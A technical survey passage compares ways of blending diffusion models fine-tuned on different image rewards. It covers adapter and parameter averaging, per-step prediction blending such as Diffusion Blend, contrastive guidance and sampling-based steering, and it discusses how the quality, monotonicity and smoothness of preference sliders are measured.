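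Clark and colleagues then added an adapter trained on PickScore to one trained on HPS v2, with a separate coefficient for each. The coefficients did not have to sum to one, so a user could apply both adapters at full strength. In the ideal solution, applying both at full strength corresponds to equal preference weights with half the KL strength. Images made with both adapters were more detailed and more saturated than the original model's, and their style changed smoothly with the coefficients. Clark and colleagues show these results only as pictures, without reward scores, so we can't tell how the mixture compares with a model trained on both rewards.

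### Averaging the factors is a different operation

The recipe above averages the LoRA products $BA$. Averaging the stored matrices $B$ and $A$ separately gives a different result. Consider two rank-1 adapters for a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

$$B_1A_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_2A_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

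The average of the products is on the left below, and the product of the averaged factors is on the right:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.25\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

Averaging the factors halves the intended changes and adds two cross terms, $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$, that neither adapter contained. It can even cancel the changes entirely. If $B_2 = -B_1$ and $A_2 = -A_1$, the two adapters make identical changes to the layer, but their averaged factors are zero. If both adapters have the same $A$, averaging the factors gives the same result as averaging the changes. The two $A$ matrices can be nearly the same when both runs start from the same random $A$ and change it little.

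The products are easy to average exactly. One way is to place $w_1B_1$ and $w_2B_2$ side by side and stack $A_1$ on top of $A_2$. Multiplying these larger matrices gives $w_1B_1A_1 + w_2B_2A_2$, with no cross terms. The rank doubles, but generation takes no extra computation if we add the result to the layer's original matrix.

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used both operations on FLUX.2-dev, a model with 32 billion parameters. They trained one adapter with rewards for human preference, following the prompt and leaving out unrequested content. They trained a second with the same rewards plus detectors for garbled text and unwanted photorealism. When a detector found a problem, the image received no credit for a high preference score.

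The table shows how often each model beat the original FLUX.2-dev on 1,000 prompts, according to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The columns show which preference model the training used: one that Ban and colleagues built from about 5 million votes on the Arena website, or PickScore.

| Model | Arena preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained without detectors | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Adapter trained with detectors | 63.5% | 57.1% |
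| Equal average of these two adapters | 66.0% | 62.6% |
| Equal average of two checkpoints from one run | 64.4% | 56.1% |

The average of the two adapters did better than either one. With PickScore, the gain is fairly large, and the control suggests that it comes from combining different rewards rather than from averaging itself. Both PickScore averages used the factors, so the comparison is fair. It also shows that averaging factors is not always harmful. With the Arena model, the average of the two adapters used exact products while the control used factors, so the small difference between them is hard to interpret. Votes on the Arena website gave the averaged model a rating of 1202 and the adapter without detectors 1190, but the margin of error was about 13 points.

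Ban and colleagues tested only an equal mixture of adapters trained on mostly the same rewards. Their result shows that averaging can produce a better fixed model, even at this scale, but not that a user can move smoothly between competing rewards.

### Weak results at middle balances

Cheng and colleagues tested averaging on rewards with less in common. They used reinforcement learning to train one version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward and another on VILA, rescaled to run from −2 to 2. Each cell below gives the average ImageReward score, then the average VILA score. The middle column is calculated from the scores of the two single-reward models.

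| Preference weight on ImageReward | Averaged parameters | Random choice between the two models | Model trained for that balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.20, 0.23 | −0.07, 0.34 | 0.24, 0.38 |
| 0.5 | −0.12, −0.04 | 0.11, 0.15 | 0.34, 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.21, −0.14 | 0.29, −0.04 | 0.43, −0.11 |

The original model scored −0.22 and −0.14 on the two rewards. At equal weights, averaging improved each reward by only about a sixth as much as the model trained on that reward alone. Averaging did worse than a random choice between the two models on both rewards at all three balances, so linear mode connectivity fails here. The shortfall is largest at equal weights, as the error formula predicts.

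The difference from Rame and colleagues' experiment probably has several causes. Reinforcement learning may have moved the models further apart than one round of training on filtered images. Training on one reward also did less to improve the other: training on ImageReward slightly lowered the VILA score, and training on VILA barely changed ImageReward. The way the adapters are combined could matter too. If the cross terms have little effect, averaging the factors at equal weights leaves each adapter at a quarter of its strength instead of half, which would also produce a model close to the original. Anyone repeating the comparison should check whether the code averages the factors or their products.

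Cheng and colleagues tested averaging as a baseline for their own method, Diffusion Blend, whose lead over averaging grew as they went from two rewards to four. Golan and colleagues also compared averaging with their own method, ParetoSlider. Averaging covered a smaller range of trade-offs than ParetoSlider, but at least as large a range as models trained separately for fixed balances. Researchers have little incentive to tune a baseline as carefully as their own method, so averaging may work better than these results suggest. But less careful tuning is unlikely to explain all of the shortfall in the table.

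Other results are more favourable. In the CaPO experiments on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a merger of three single-reward models nearly matched CaPO itself. Rame and colleagues averaged five captioning models, each trained for a different metric, and the result beat the starting model on every metric except the one the starting model had already been optimised for. Having many rewards therefore doesn't rule out averaging. The evidence supports averaging when the rewards are related and the fine-tuning is modest, but there is less reason to trust the slider's middle settings when the rewards conflict.

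Rame and colleagues also tried averaging the predictions of two captioning models instead of their parameters. This worked better, but it doubled the computation because both networks had to run.

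## Can separately trained models be blended while an image is being generated?

A diffusion model makes dozens of predictions for each image, so the sampler can combine several models by averaging their predictions at every denoising step. This avoids the error that the network's nonlinearity causes when we average the models' parameters instead. Cheng and colleagues built Diffusion Blend on this idea. It needs one model per reward, each fine-tuned from the same reference model at the same KL strength. Users set the preference weights when they generate an image.

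### How the denoising steps combine

The best model for a reward $r$ is $p^* \propto p_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\alpha)$. The sampler works on noisy images, so it needs the score of this distribution after $t$ steps of noise. Any noisy image $x_t$ could have come from many finished images $x_0$. Adding up their contributions and applying Bayes' rule gives

$$p^*_t(x_t) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref},t}(x_t)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(r(x_0)/\alpha)\,\big|\,x_t\big]$$

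The average covers the finished images that the reference model could produce from $x_t$. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives the score of the ideal fine-tuned model:

$$\nabla\log p^*_t(x_t) = \nabla\log p_{\text{ref},t}(x_t) + \nabla\log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(r(x_0)/\alpha)\,\big|\,x_t\big]$$

Ideal fine-tuning therefore adds one term to the reference model's score, and this term points towards noisy images that are likely to become high-reward images. The drift, which is the non-random part of a denoising step, depends linearly on the score, so it changes by that term times a known factor.

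The new term is not linear in $r$, because of the exponential and the logarithm. Cheng and colleagues remove both by exchanging the average and the exponential:

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(r(x_0)/\alpha)\,\big|\,x_t\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0)\,\big|\,x_t\big]$$

The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so each reward now contributes separately. If $s_i$ is the score from the model trained on reward $i$, the score for any balance is approximately

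$$s_w(x_t) \;\approx\; \sum_i w_i\,s_i(x_t)$$

At each step, the sampler runs every model on the same noisy image, averages their predictions using the preference weights, and takes one ordinary denoising step with the result.

### What the exchange costs

Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to become a picture with reward 0 or one with reward 1. At $\alpha = 1$, the exact expression is 0.62 and the approximation is 0.50. At $\alpha = 0.1$, they are 9.3 and 5. When $\alpha$ is small, the exact value depends mostly on the best possible outcome, while the approximation still weights both outcomes equally.

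The blend avoids part of this error, because each fine-tuned model has, in theory, learned the exact term for its own reward. The remaining error comes only from combining them. For two rewards with preference weights $w$ and $1-w$, expanding the logarithms to second order shows that the weighted sum of the exact terms exceeds the exact term for the weighted sum by about

$$\frac{w(1-w)}{2\alpha^2}\;\mathrm{Var}\big(r_1 - r_2\,\big|\,x_t\big)$$

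The error in the blended score is the gradient of this quantity. The error is zero at both ends of the slider and when the two rewards always differ by the same amount. Halving $\alpha$ doubles the useful term but quadruples the error. The error pulls the sampler towards noisy images that could still become either a picture that does well on the first reward or one that does well on the second.

Cheng and colleagues bound the error from the exchange without a second-order expansion. Their bound grows with three things:

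- how strongly the unpredictable part of the reward responds to small changes in the noisy image;
- how widely $\exp(r/\alpha)$ varies among the possible finished images, relative to its average;
- how much the shape of the reward's distribution, and not just its position, changes with the noisy image.

All three shrink late in denoising, when the noisy image nearly determines the finished one. The last two grow when $\alpha$ is very small, and Cheng and colleagues warn that the method might then fail. Their experiments used $\alpha = 0.1$. At that value, a reward half a point higher multiplies an image's probability under the ideal model by about 150, so there is little theoretical assurance that the method will work. The trained models probably fell well short of the ideal ones, which may have kept the error small.

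### One adapter per step

For models stored as LoRA adapters, Diffusion Blend has a variant that saves compute by not running every model at every step. Instead, the sampler draws one adapter at random at each step, with the preference weights as probabilities, and uses only that adapter.

This works because the random choices average out over many small steps. With $n$ steps, each choice shifts the image by an amount proportional to $1/n$, so together the $n$ choices add variance proportional to $1/n$. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinitely many steps, drawing adapters gives the same distribution of images as averaging the drifts. Drawing one model per image would instead produce one of two kinds of picture at random.

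### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5

The main test used the two fine-tuned models from the earlier comparison with parameter averaging, one for ImageReward and one for VILA. Cheng and colleagues trained them with DPOK as adapters of rank 4, on 25 prompts about coloured objects, such as a green banana. They tested on 1,000 similar prompts that GPT-4 had written. The table gives the results at equal preference weights:

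| Method | ImageReward | VILA | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.22 | −0.14 | 5.5 |
| Model trained for this balance | 0.34 | 0.14 | 5.5 |
| Diffusion Blend | 0.27 | 0.21 | 11.1 |
| One random adapter per step | 0.31 | 0.14 | 5.6 |
| Averaged parameters | −0.12 | −0.04 | 5.5 |
| CoDe | 0.30 | −0.04 | 185.3 |
| Reward gradients | −0.08 | 0.14 | 121.6 |

CoDe and the reward-gradient method need no fine-tuned models. CoDe generates 20 candidates, scores their previews every few steps and continues from the best one. The reward-gradient method calculates how to change the noisy image to raise the score of its preview.

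The blend and the model trained for this balance both average 0.24 over the two rewards. The 0.42 that Cheng and colleagues report for the blend is its gain over the original model's average of −0.18. The random variant does almost as well and takes hardly any extra time, so it seems the better choice for most uses. At a preference weight of 0.2 on ImageReward, the blend matches the specially trained model on VILA but scores only 0.05 on ImageReward, compared with that model's 0.24.

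Cheng and colleagues also trained on all 550 GenEval prompts and tested on 700 new ones, scoring the images with the same two reward models. At equal weights, the blend scored 0.13 on ImageReward and 0.47 on VILA. Picking one of the two fine-tuned models at random for each image would average about 0.04 and 0.42. The blend did better than random picking on both rewards, while parameter averaging did worse on both, scoring −0.09 and 0.21.

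The blend also worked for rewards that conflict directly. With equal weights on the two rewards, it scored 1.00 on JPEG compressibility and 0.18 on VILA, compared with 0.30 and 0.02 for averaged parameters.

The next table shows the average gain over the original model as compressibility and then PickScore join the first two rewards, always with equal weights:

| Number of rewards | Diffusion Blend | One random adapter per step | Averaged parameters |
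|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

Adding compressibility cut the blend's gain on ImageReward from 0.54 to 0.30 and on VILA from 0.38 to 0.29. The average gain stayed almost constant because compressibility itself rose by 0.75.

These tests used a small model and mostly short, simple prompts. The only test on the larger Stable Diffusion XL used a single prompt, an orange sandwich, for both training and testing. In that test, the blend scored 0.25 and 0.55 at equal weights, compared with about 0.12 and 0.56 for choosing randomly between the two models.

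### Noise and multiplication don't commute

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Gradient Guidance for Test-Time Multi-Preference Alignment of Diffusion Models*, describe a more general reason why blended scores miss their target. The ideal model for a balance is a geometric mixture, $\prod_i p_i^{w_i}$. To sample from it, the sampler needs the score of that mixture after noise. The blended score instead belongs to a distribution that adds noise to each model first and multiplies afterwards:

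$$\prod_i \big(p_{i,t}\big)^{w_i} \;\neq\; \Big(\prod_i p_i^{w_i}\Big)_t$$

Adding noise blurs a distribution, and multiplying two blurred distributions generally gives a different result from multiplying the originals and then blurring. The two results match only when no noise is left, and by then the earlier steps have determined most of the image. The mismatch remains even if every model predicts its own score perfectly. When the models share a reference and the preference weights sum to one, it is the same error that comes from combining the exact terms in Diffusion Blend.

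Blending two distributions and then adding noise gives a different result from adding the noise first, and a one-dimensional example shows the size of the difference. Suppose two models generate numbers instead of images, and their outputs follow bell curves centred on zero, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 9. Their equal geometric mixture is a bell curve with variance 1.8, and adding noise of variance 1 raises that to 2.8. Adding the noise first gives variances of 2 and 10, whose equal geometric mixture has variance 3.33.

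This error carries through to the final samples. With perfect scores and infinitely many steps, a sampler that adds no fresh noise ends with a variance of 3 instead of 1.8, and a standard sampler that adds fresh noise at each step ends with 2.47. Both variances are too large, though smaller than the variance of 5 that results from picking one of the two models at random for each sample. If the two curves had equal variances and different centres, the blend would be exact.

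Taking extra sampling steps at each noise level or reweighting a batch of partly denoised images can reduce the mismatch. Lu and colleagues mention both methods but use neither, relying on experiments to show that the uncorrected blend is useful.

### An exact formula for a different objective

Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, derive a blending rule that they describe as free of approximation error. Ordinary fine-tuning weighs the reward of the finished image against the KL penalty. To derive their rule, they change this objective to optimize each denoising step separately, assuming that the reference model will complete the image from there.

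Under that assumption, the value of a partly denoised image is $\mathbb{E}[r(x_0)\,|\,x_t]$, the average reward of the images that the reference model would make from it. This is linear in the reward, so the best step for a weighted sum is exactly the geometric mixture of the best steps for the single rewards. If each step is a Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, the mixture is another Gaussian with

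$$\frac{1}{\sigma_w^2} = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \mu_w = \sigma_w^2\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2}\,\mu_i$$

When all the variances are equal, $\mu_w$ is the plain weighted average of the means, which is Diffusion Blend's rule.

The proof holds only for the step-level objective. Under the original objective, the value of a partly denoised image is $\alpha\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(r(x_0)/\alpha)\,|\,x_t]$. Diffusion Blend approximates this with the plain average of the reward, while the step-level method uses that average as its objective. The formula therefore doesn't remove the mismatch between the blended steps and the intended mixture of finished images.

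The experiment doesn't meet the theorem's conditions either. Zhang and colleagues trained their two models with DPOK, which optimises the reward of the finished image. They also gave the models different amounts of fresh noise per step, so the ImageReward model's variance was 64% of the VILA model's. At equal preference weights, the formula then gives the ImageReward model 61% of the influence on the mean because of a sampler setting unrelated to the user's taste.

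On 25 test prompts, the method scored 0.61 on ImageReward and 0.26 on VILA at equal weights. Averaging the parameters gave 0.38 and 0.04, and the original model scored 0.22 and −0.15. The method took twice as long per image as the original model. Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with Diffusion Blend because, they said, Diffusion Blend requires equal variances. They could have compared the two using models with the same noise setting, but the two rules would then have given the same result.

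### Changing the KL strength afterwards

Ren and colleagues changed the KL strength of a language model after training by mixing it with its reference model. Diffusion Blend has a variant that does the same at each denoising step, with a user setting $\lambda$:

$$s_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{ref}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

The result approximates a model trained with KL strength $\alpha/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 2$, the sampler extrapolates past the fine-tuned model to half the KL strength. In Cheng and colleagues' tests with ImageReward, the sampler's average reward closely followed that of models retrained for each strength. The random-adapter shortcut doesn't work for $\lambda$ above 1, because $1-\lambda$ is negative and can't serve as a probability.

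Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, arrived at the same formula by starting from classifier-free guidance, a standard technique in which the sampler runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Reinforcement learning guidance instead exaggerates the difference between the predictions of the fine-tuned and reference models.

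Jin and colleagues call the setting mathematically equivalent to a change in KL strength, but they argue this only for the limit in which the noise has vanished, not for the earlier steps, where the order of adding noise and multiplying matters. If the wide bell curve in the example above is the reference model and the narrow one is the fine-tuned model, $\lambda = 0.5$ should double the KL strength, but the result has the same excess variance as in that example.

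They tested the claim on a one-dimensional mixture of two bell curves, and the results closely matched the theory. The test was easy because their reward was linear, so it shifted each curve without changing its width, and blends of equally wide curves are exact. The blend could get only the proportions of the two curves wrong, and the reward was weak enough that ideal fine-tuning changed their ratio by a factor of about five.

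The evidence on images is mixed. Jin and colleagues report improvements across several training methods and tasks, including text rendering and compressibility. They also report higher PickScores at larger settings on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Lu and colleagues applied the formula to a Diffusion-DPO version of Stable Diffusion XL and raised its PickScore from 22.41 to 22.48. However, their default setting for that model was 0.75, which is interpolation rather than extrapolation, and PickScore fell again at large settings. For a preference-trained version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, no setting they tried beat the fine-tuned model itself.

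### Subtracting an unwanted model

A negative coefficient can also push images away from something a model does badly. Lu and colleagues point out that it is often easier to find a model with an unwanted trait than one that reliably avoids it. Public collections contain many models fine-tuned to draw in one style, for example. Contrastive gradient guidance uses such a model as an "anti-expert" and subtracts its prediction:

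$$s = s_{\text{anchor}} + \sum_i \gamma_i\,\big(s_{\text{favoured},i} - s_{\text{unfavoured},i}\big)$$

The anchor keeps the image realistic, and each pair of models defines one preference with its own strength $\gamma_i$. The formula reduces to Diffusion Blend if the reference model is both the anchor and every unfavoured model, and the strengths are preference weights. The models must use the same image representation and noise schedule so that their predictions refer to the same noisy image.

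Subtracting a model can leave the sampler with no valid target, a risk that weighted averaging avoids. Suppose the anchor and the favoured model are the same bell curve with variance 1, and the anti-expert is a bell curve with the same mean and variance 0.5. At $\gamma = 1$, the formula's target is the anchor squared divided by the anti-expert, which is flat, and no probability distribution is flat over all numbers.

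Lu and colleagues tested style removal with a Studio Ghibli model as the anti-expert, on 12 prompts that explicitly asked for that style. They compared it with a negative prompt, a written list of things to avoid. When both methods removed the same amount of style, the negative prompt made the drawings look more like photographs, while the anti-expert kept them as illustrations. The anti-expert's images also stayed closer to the originals, with a CLIP similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for the negative prompt. When the style being removed was van Gogh's, neither method made the pictures look more like photographs.

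The paper's largest test combined five preferences on Stable Diffusion XL, each represented by a pair of models. Three pairs each set a model trained for PickScore, safety or ImageReward against the original model. The redness pair used models trained on reddened and less red images, and the realism pair set a photographic model against an anime model. The test used 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts and a strength of 1 for every pair.

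| Method | PickScore | ImageReward | Safety | Redness | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.11 | 0.86 | 0.958 | 5.91 | 3.50 |
| FK Steering on the average reward | 22.26 | 1.06 | 0.958 | 5.88 | 3.76 |
| Sum of five parameter changes | 22.18 | 1.15 | 0.937 | 6.50 | 2.37 |
| Contrastive gradient guidance | 22.48 | 1.21 | 0.974 | 5.94 | 4.12 |

Safety is the share of images that pass a detector for sexual content. FK Steering generates several candidates at once and repeatedly copies the ones whose previews score well. Contrastive gradient guidance was the only method to improve all five averages, but its gains on safety and redness were small, and the confidence intervals for safety overlap. In a repeat run, it beat the original on 79% of prompts for ImageReward and 73% for PickScore, but only 55% for redness and 53% for realism.

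The comparison with summed parameters is also less clear than it looks in the table. Adding five changes at full strength moves the model very far from the original. On the first 200 prompts, adding them at half strength gave a slightly higher ImageReward than contrastive guidance (1.17 against 1.15) and better realism (3.37 against 2.58), but lower safety and redness. Contrastive guidance's realism of 2.58 on those prompts is far below its 4.12 on all 500. Differences between the prompts probably don't explain this gap, because the full-strength sum scored about the same on both sets (2.23 and 2.37).

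The preferences have unequal influence even when every pair has a strength of 1. The safety pair's two predictions differed more than five times as much as the ImageReward pair's, so safety had a much larger effect on each step. The differences between models' predictions therefore need a common scale, just as rewards do. The five pairs also require eight runs of the network at every step.

### Blending without fine-tuned models

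*Sample Reward Soups* does away with fine-tuning and uses only a pre-trained model and the reward models. *Sample Reward Soups* (2026) starts from a simple way to steer one denoising step. The sampler makes 30 slightly different versions of the next noisy image by adding random noise $z_n$ to its mean $\mu$, and scores a preview of each. It then estimates the direction in which the reward rises:

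$$g = \frac{1}{N\sqrt{\beta_t}}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\big(\mu + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,z_n\big)\,z_n$$

Here $N = 30$ and $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise at that step. The formula gives more weight to changes that led to higher scores, and the sampler moves $\mu$ in that direction. Like reinforcement learning, the method doesn't need the reward's gradient.

Generating images for many balances this way would require a new set of scores for each balance at every step. To avoid this, the method follows one path per reward, all starting from the same noise, and computes a direction $g_i$ for each path. For each intermediate balance, it then uses a weighted average of these directions, with a correction for the distance between the paths.

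This borrowing works only while the paths are close together relative to the noise. The method shares the directions for the first 20 of 50 steps, then scores each balance separately. During those 20 steps, the overlap between the paths' distributions was above 0.4 for more than half of the image's coordinates, on a scale where 1 means complete overlap. The overlap over thousands of coordinates together would be practically zero, so the justification for sharing is only a rule of thumb. In the experiments, sharing for 20 steps reduced quality only slightly, while sharing for all 50 gave a noticeably worse range of trade-offs.

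For six balances of two rewards, sharing reduced the number of reward evaluations from 15,000 to 10,200 and the time from 28.8 to 21.1 minutes, which is still about three and a half minutes per picture. Nearly all the time went into decoding the model's internal representation into images for scoring, and the reward models took less than a minute. Sharing saves nothing when a user wants a single intermediate picture, because the two single-reward paths need as many evaluations per step as scoring that picture directly. The saving comes only from generating several balances together.

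On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method reached better trade-offs between rewards than parameter averaging did with models from three fine-tuning methods. *Sample Reward Soups* attributes this partly to less over-optimisation. Scores on rewards not used for steering also favoured the method, although steering lowered some of them. In one test on animal prompts, steering only for aesthetics lowered the CLIP score from 0.257 to 0.232, while the fine-tuned models' scores fell to between 0.113 and 0.224.

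Steering with a reward can also produce plainly wrong pictures. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) tested the much larger FLUX.1 model with a reward for brightness in one region of a picture of a welder. Ordinary reward guidance raised the brightness by removing the welder. A modified method, reward damping, brightened the region and kept the welder.

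## How can one tell whether the control works?

A preference slider should offer good trade-offs between rewards, and the reward scores should follow the slider's setting. Moving the slider a little should change the picture a little, and no setting should damage qualities that the rewards don't measure. Researchers measure these properties separately, and a slider that does well on one measure can still be useless.

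*UniSlider* (Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues, 2026) describes three common failures. In a dead zone, moving the slider barely changes the picture. At a jump, a small movement changes it a lot. In a reversal, moving the slider forward undoes part of the earlier change. The paper studies sliders that set the strength of a single edit, but a slider between two rewards can fail in the same ways.

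### Hypervolume

Hypervolume measures the quality of the trade-offs. Suppose a slider has three settings, with average scores on two rewards of (0.9, 0.2), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.8). If the reference point is (0, 0), each setting dominates a rectangle of worse outcomes. The hypervolume is the total area that the rectangles cover:

$$0.9\times0.2 \;+\; 0.6\times(0.6-0.2) \;+\; 0.2\times(0.8-0.6) \;=\; 0.18+0.24+0.04 \;=\; 0.46$$

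Each term adds only the area that the earlier rectangles miss. Without the middle setting, the total would be 0.30, so a good compromise raises the hypervolume. A fourth setting at (0.5, 0.5) would add nothing, because (0.6, 0.6) dominates it.

The hypervolume depends on the reference point. Moving that point to (−1, −1) raises the hypervolume to 3.16 and cuts the middle setting's contribution from 35% of the total to 5%. *In-Context Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) uses the worst value of each objective as the reference point and divides the hypervolume by that of the best possible front, which gives a share between 0 and 1. Nobody knows the best possible front for an image generator, so hypervolumes are useful only for comparing methods on the same rewards and scale.

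Hypervolume also ignores the order of the settings, so shuffling the slider's labels would not change it. If hypervolume is based on average scores, a setting that produces a photograph half the time and a sketch the other half can be indistinguishable from one that always produces something in between. To tell them apart, one has to check how much the scores vary among images made at the same setting.

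### Monotonicity and smoothness

Monotonicity means that the scores follow the setting. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of settings, and $d_k$ is the difference between a setting's position on the slider and its rank by score. The correlation is 1 when the scores are in perfect order and −1 when the order is reversed.

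The Spearman correlation between the control's setting and the score depends only on the order of the scores. If five increasing settings score 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.80 and 0.81, the correlation is 1, although nearly all the change happens between the third and fourth settings. Swapping the 0.11 and the 0.12, which no user would notice, lowers it to 0.9.

A common measure of smoothness is the largest LPIPS distance between images generated at neighbouring settings. LPIPS compares the features that an image-recognition network finds in two images, so it tracks visible differences better than a pixel comparison does. This measure detects sudden jumps, but a slider that changes nothing also gets a perfect score of zero. The score also depends on the number of settings tested, because fewer settings mean larger steps between them.

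Other definitions score a useless slider differently. *FlowSlider* (2026) measures the share of steps at which neither the image's match to the target text nor its distance from the original falls, so a slider that does nothing passes every step. *SliderEdit++* (Zarei, Nag and colleagues, 2026) asks vision-language models which of two neighbouring images shows the edit more strongly, and counts ties as failures. It also multiplies its smoothness score by the strength of the full edit. *FreeSliders* (2025) criticises a popular score that compares a neutral setting with only one other, because a slider with abrupt transitions and flat ends can still score high.

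### Photorealism against sketch

Golan and colleagues used hypervolume, rank correlation and LPIPS to compare ParetoSlider with three alternatives on 100 test prompts. One alternative is prompt rewriting, in which a language model rewords the prompt to ask for a photograph, a sketch or an equal blend. Another uses five separate fixed-balance models, one per setting.

| Method | Settings | Hypervolume | Rank correlation | Largest LPIPS step |
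|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoSlider | 5 | 0.024 | 0.962 | 0.529 |
| Prompt rewriting | 3 | 0.011 | 1.000 | 0.615 |
| Averaged parameters (Rewarded Soups) | 5 | 0.010 | 0.952 | 0.625 |
| Fixed-balance models | 5 | 0.007 | 0.870 | 0.666 |

When the test was repeated with three other pairs of evaluators, ParetoSlider had the highest hypervolume each time, between 1.7 and 2.3 times that of the best alternative. The absolute values are not very informative, since ParetoSlider's hypervolume ranged from 0.0014 to 0.247 depending on the evaluators. The standard errors of about 0.002 in the main test reflect the choice of prompts, but not the variation between training runs.

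Prompt rewriting has a perfect rank correlation partly because it has only three settings. Three scores fall into the right order by chance one time in six, and five scores one time in 120. With five settings, swapping two neighbours on one of the two rewards lowers the average correlation to 0.95, so ParetoSlider's 0.962 means that its scores are at most slightly out of order. Having only three settings is a disadvantage on the other two measures, because fewer points add to the hypervolume and the steps between them are larger. Some of the rewritten prompts already contain phrases such as "50% photorealistic and 50% charcoal sketch", so it would have been easy to test 25% and 75% as well.

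The fixed-balance models are a weak baseline. Golan and colleagues trained them on a weighted sum of raw rewards, which gives the more variable reward too much influence. With a preference weight of only 0.25 on sketches, the photorealism score dropped from 0.65 to 0.12. Part of ParetoSlider's lead therefore probably comes from standardising each reward rather than from conditioning. Training fixed-balance models on standardised rewards would show how large that part is.

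### A finer sweep

Golan and colleagues also compared their method with parameter averaging and Diffusion Blend at 21 evenly spaced balances between the two rewards. Both of those methods used the same two single-reward models. Each table cell gives the photorealism score, then the sketch score.

| Preference weight on sketch | ParetoSlider | Diffusion Blend | Averaged parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
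| 0 | 0.63, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.62, 0.14 | 0.56, 0.15 | 0.59, 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.50, 0.16 | 0.25, 0.16 | 0.13, 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.20, 0.19 | 0.10, 0.17 | 0.09, 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.16, 0.20 | 0.07, 0.19 | 0.07, 0.19 |

A smooth slider can still offer poor trade-offs. Diffusion Blend was the smoothest. Its largest LPIPS step was 0.05, compared with 0.18 for ParetoSlider and 0.25 for averaging. But at equal weights, ParetoSlider's photorealism was twice as high as Diffusion Blend's, with the same sketch score.

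Comparing methods at the same preference weight can mislead, because each method changes fastest in a different part of the slider. Comparing all the settings avoids this problem. For nearly every setting of the other two methods, some ParetoSlider setting does at least as well on both scores. The exception is the photorealistic end, where the other methods reach 0.65 and ParetoSlider reaches only 0.63.

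ParetoSlider's rank correlations were perfect to two decimal places, but parts of the slider's range still have little effect. Photorealism falls by only 0.07 as the sketch weight rises from 0 to 0.45, then by 0.31 between 0.45 and 0.65. That fifth of the range accounts for about two thirds of the total change, and the last tenth has almost no effect.

Relabelling the slider could fix this. Serrano-Lozano and colleagues' method repeatedly splits the interval with the largest visual change, then spaces the settings so that equal movements produce nearly equal changes. On 32 pictures the adapter was not trained on, the relabelled sliders were on average 3.7 times as close to perfectly even as the sliders of adapters trained on those pictures. Relabelling cannot repair reversals, but ParetoSlider has few. Each score moved in the right direction on 19 of the 20 steps, and the largest reversal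 was 0.003.

Averaging had a sharper jump, with photorealism falling from 0.53 to 0.16 as the sketch weight rose from 0.30 to 0.45. Zarei and colleagues attribute such jumps in single-adapter sliders to training only the two ends, which leaves the behaviour in between unconstrained. Longer training can make the adapter more sensitive to its scale, so that its effect appears abruptly instead of gradually. Averaging two adapters also leaves the intermediate settings untrained, so the same explanation probably applies.

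### Editing with guidance scales

Users of image editors can already balance the instruction against the original picture by adjusting the text guidance scale, which sets how strongly the sampler follows the instruction.

Golan and colleagues found little difference in the quality of the trade-offs between ParetoSlider, fixed-balance models and text guidance. The hypervolume was 0.169 for ParetoSlider, 0.167 for the fixed-balance models and 0.162 for text guidance, each with a standard error of about 0.023. ParetoSlider's scores followed the setting more reliably, with a rank correlation of 0.991 against 0.891 for text guidance. But text guidance was smoother, with a largest step of 0.162 against 0.219 for ParetoSlider. Text guidance also requires no training, though they saw visual artifacts at high guidance.

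### Evaluators that training did not use

A higher score on a training reward does not by itself show that quality has improved, because training favours any change that raises the score, including one that exploits the reward model's mistakes. When Ba and colleagues trained a model on the CLIP score alone, that score rose by 3.4% in the first 200 steps, while two human-preference scores barely moved. After 400 steps, the CLIP score was up 7.3%, but the preference scores were down 2.8% and 4.4%.

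A held-out evaluator is a model that played no part in training. Golan and colleagues describe all their evaluators as held-out, but each of the four evaluator pairs overlaps with training. Three pairs use CLIP, and ParetoSlider's warm-up used the CLIP score. The fourth combines Qwen, a vision-language model, with a classifier called SigLIP. One of these two was also the sketch reward, which Golan and colleagues describe as SigLIP in one place and Qwen in another. The evaluators often used different instructions from the training rewards, which limits the problem but does not remove it.

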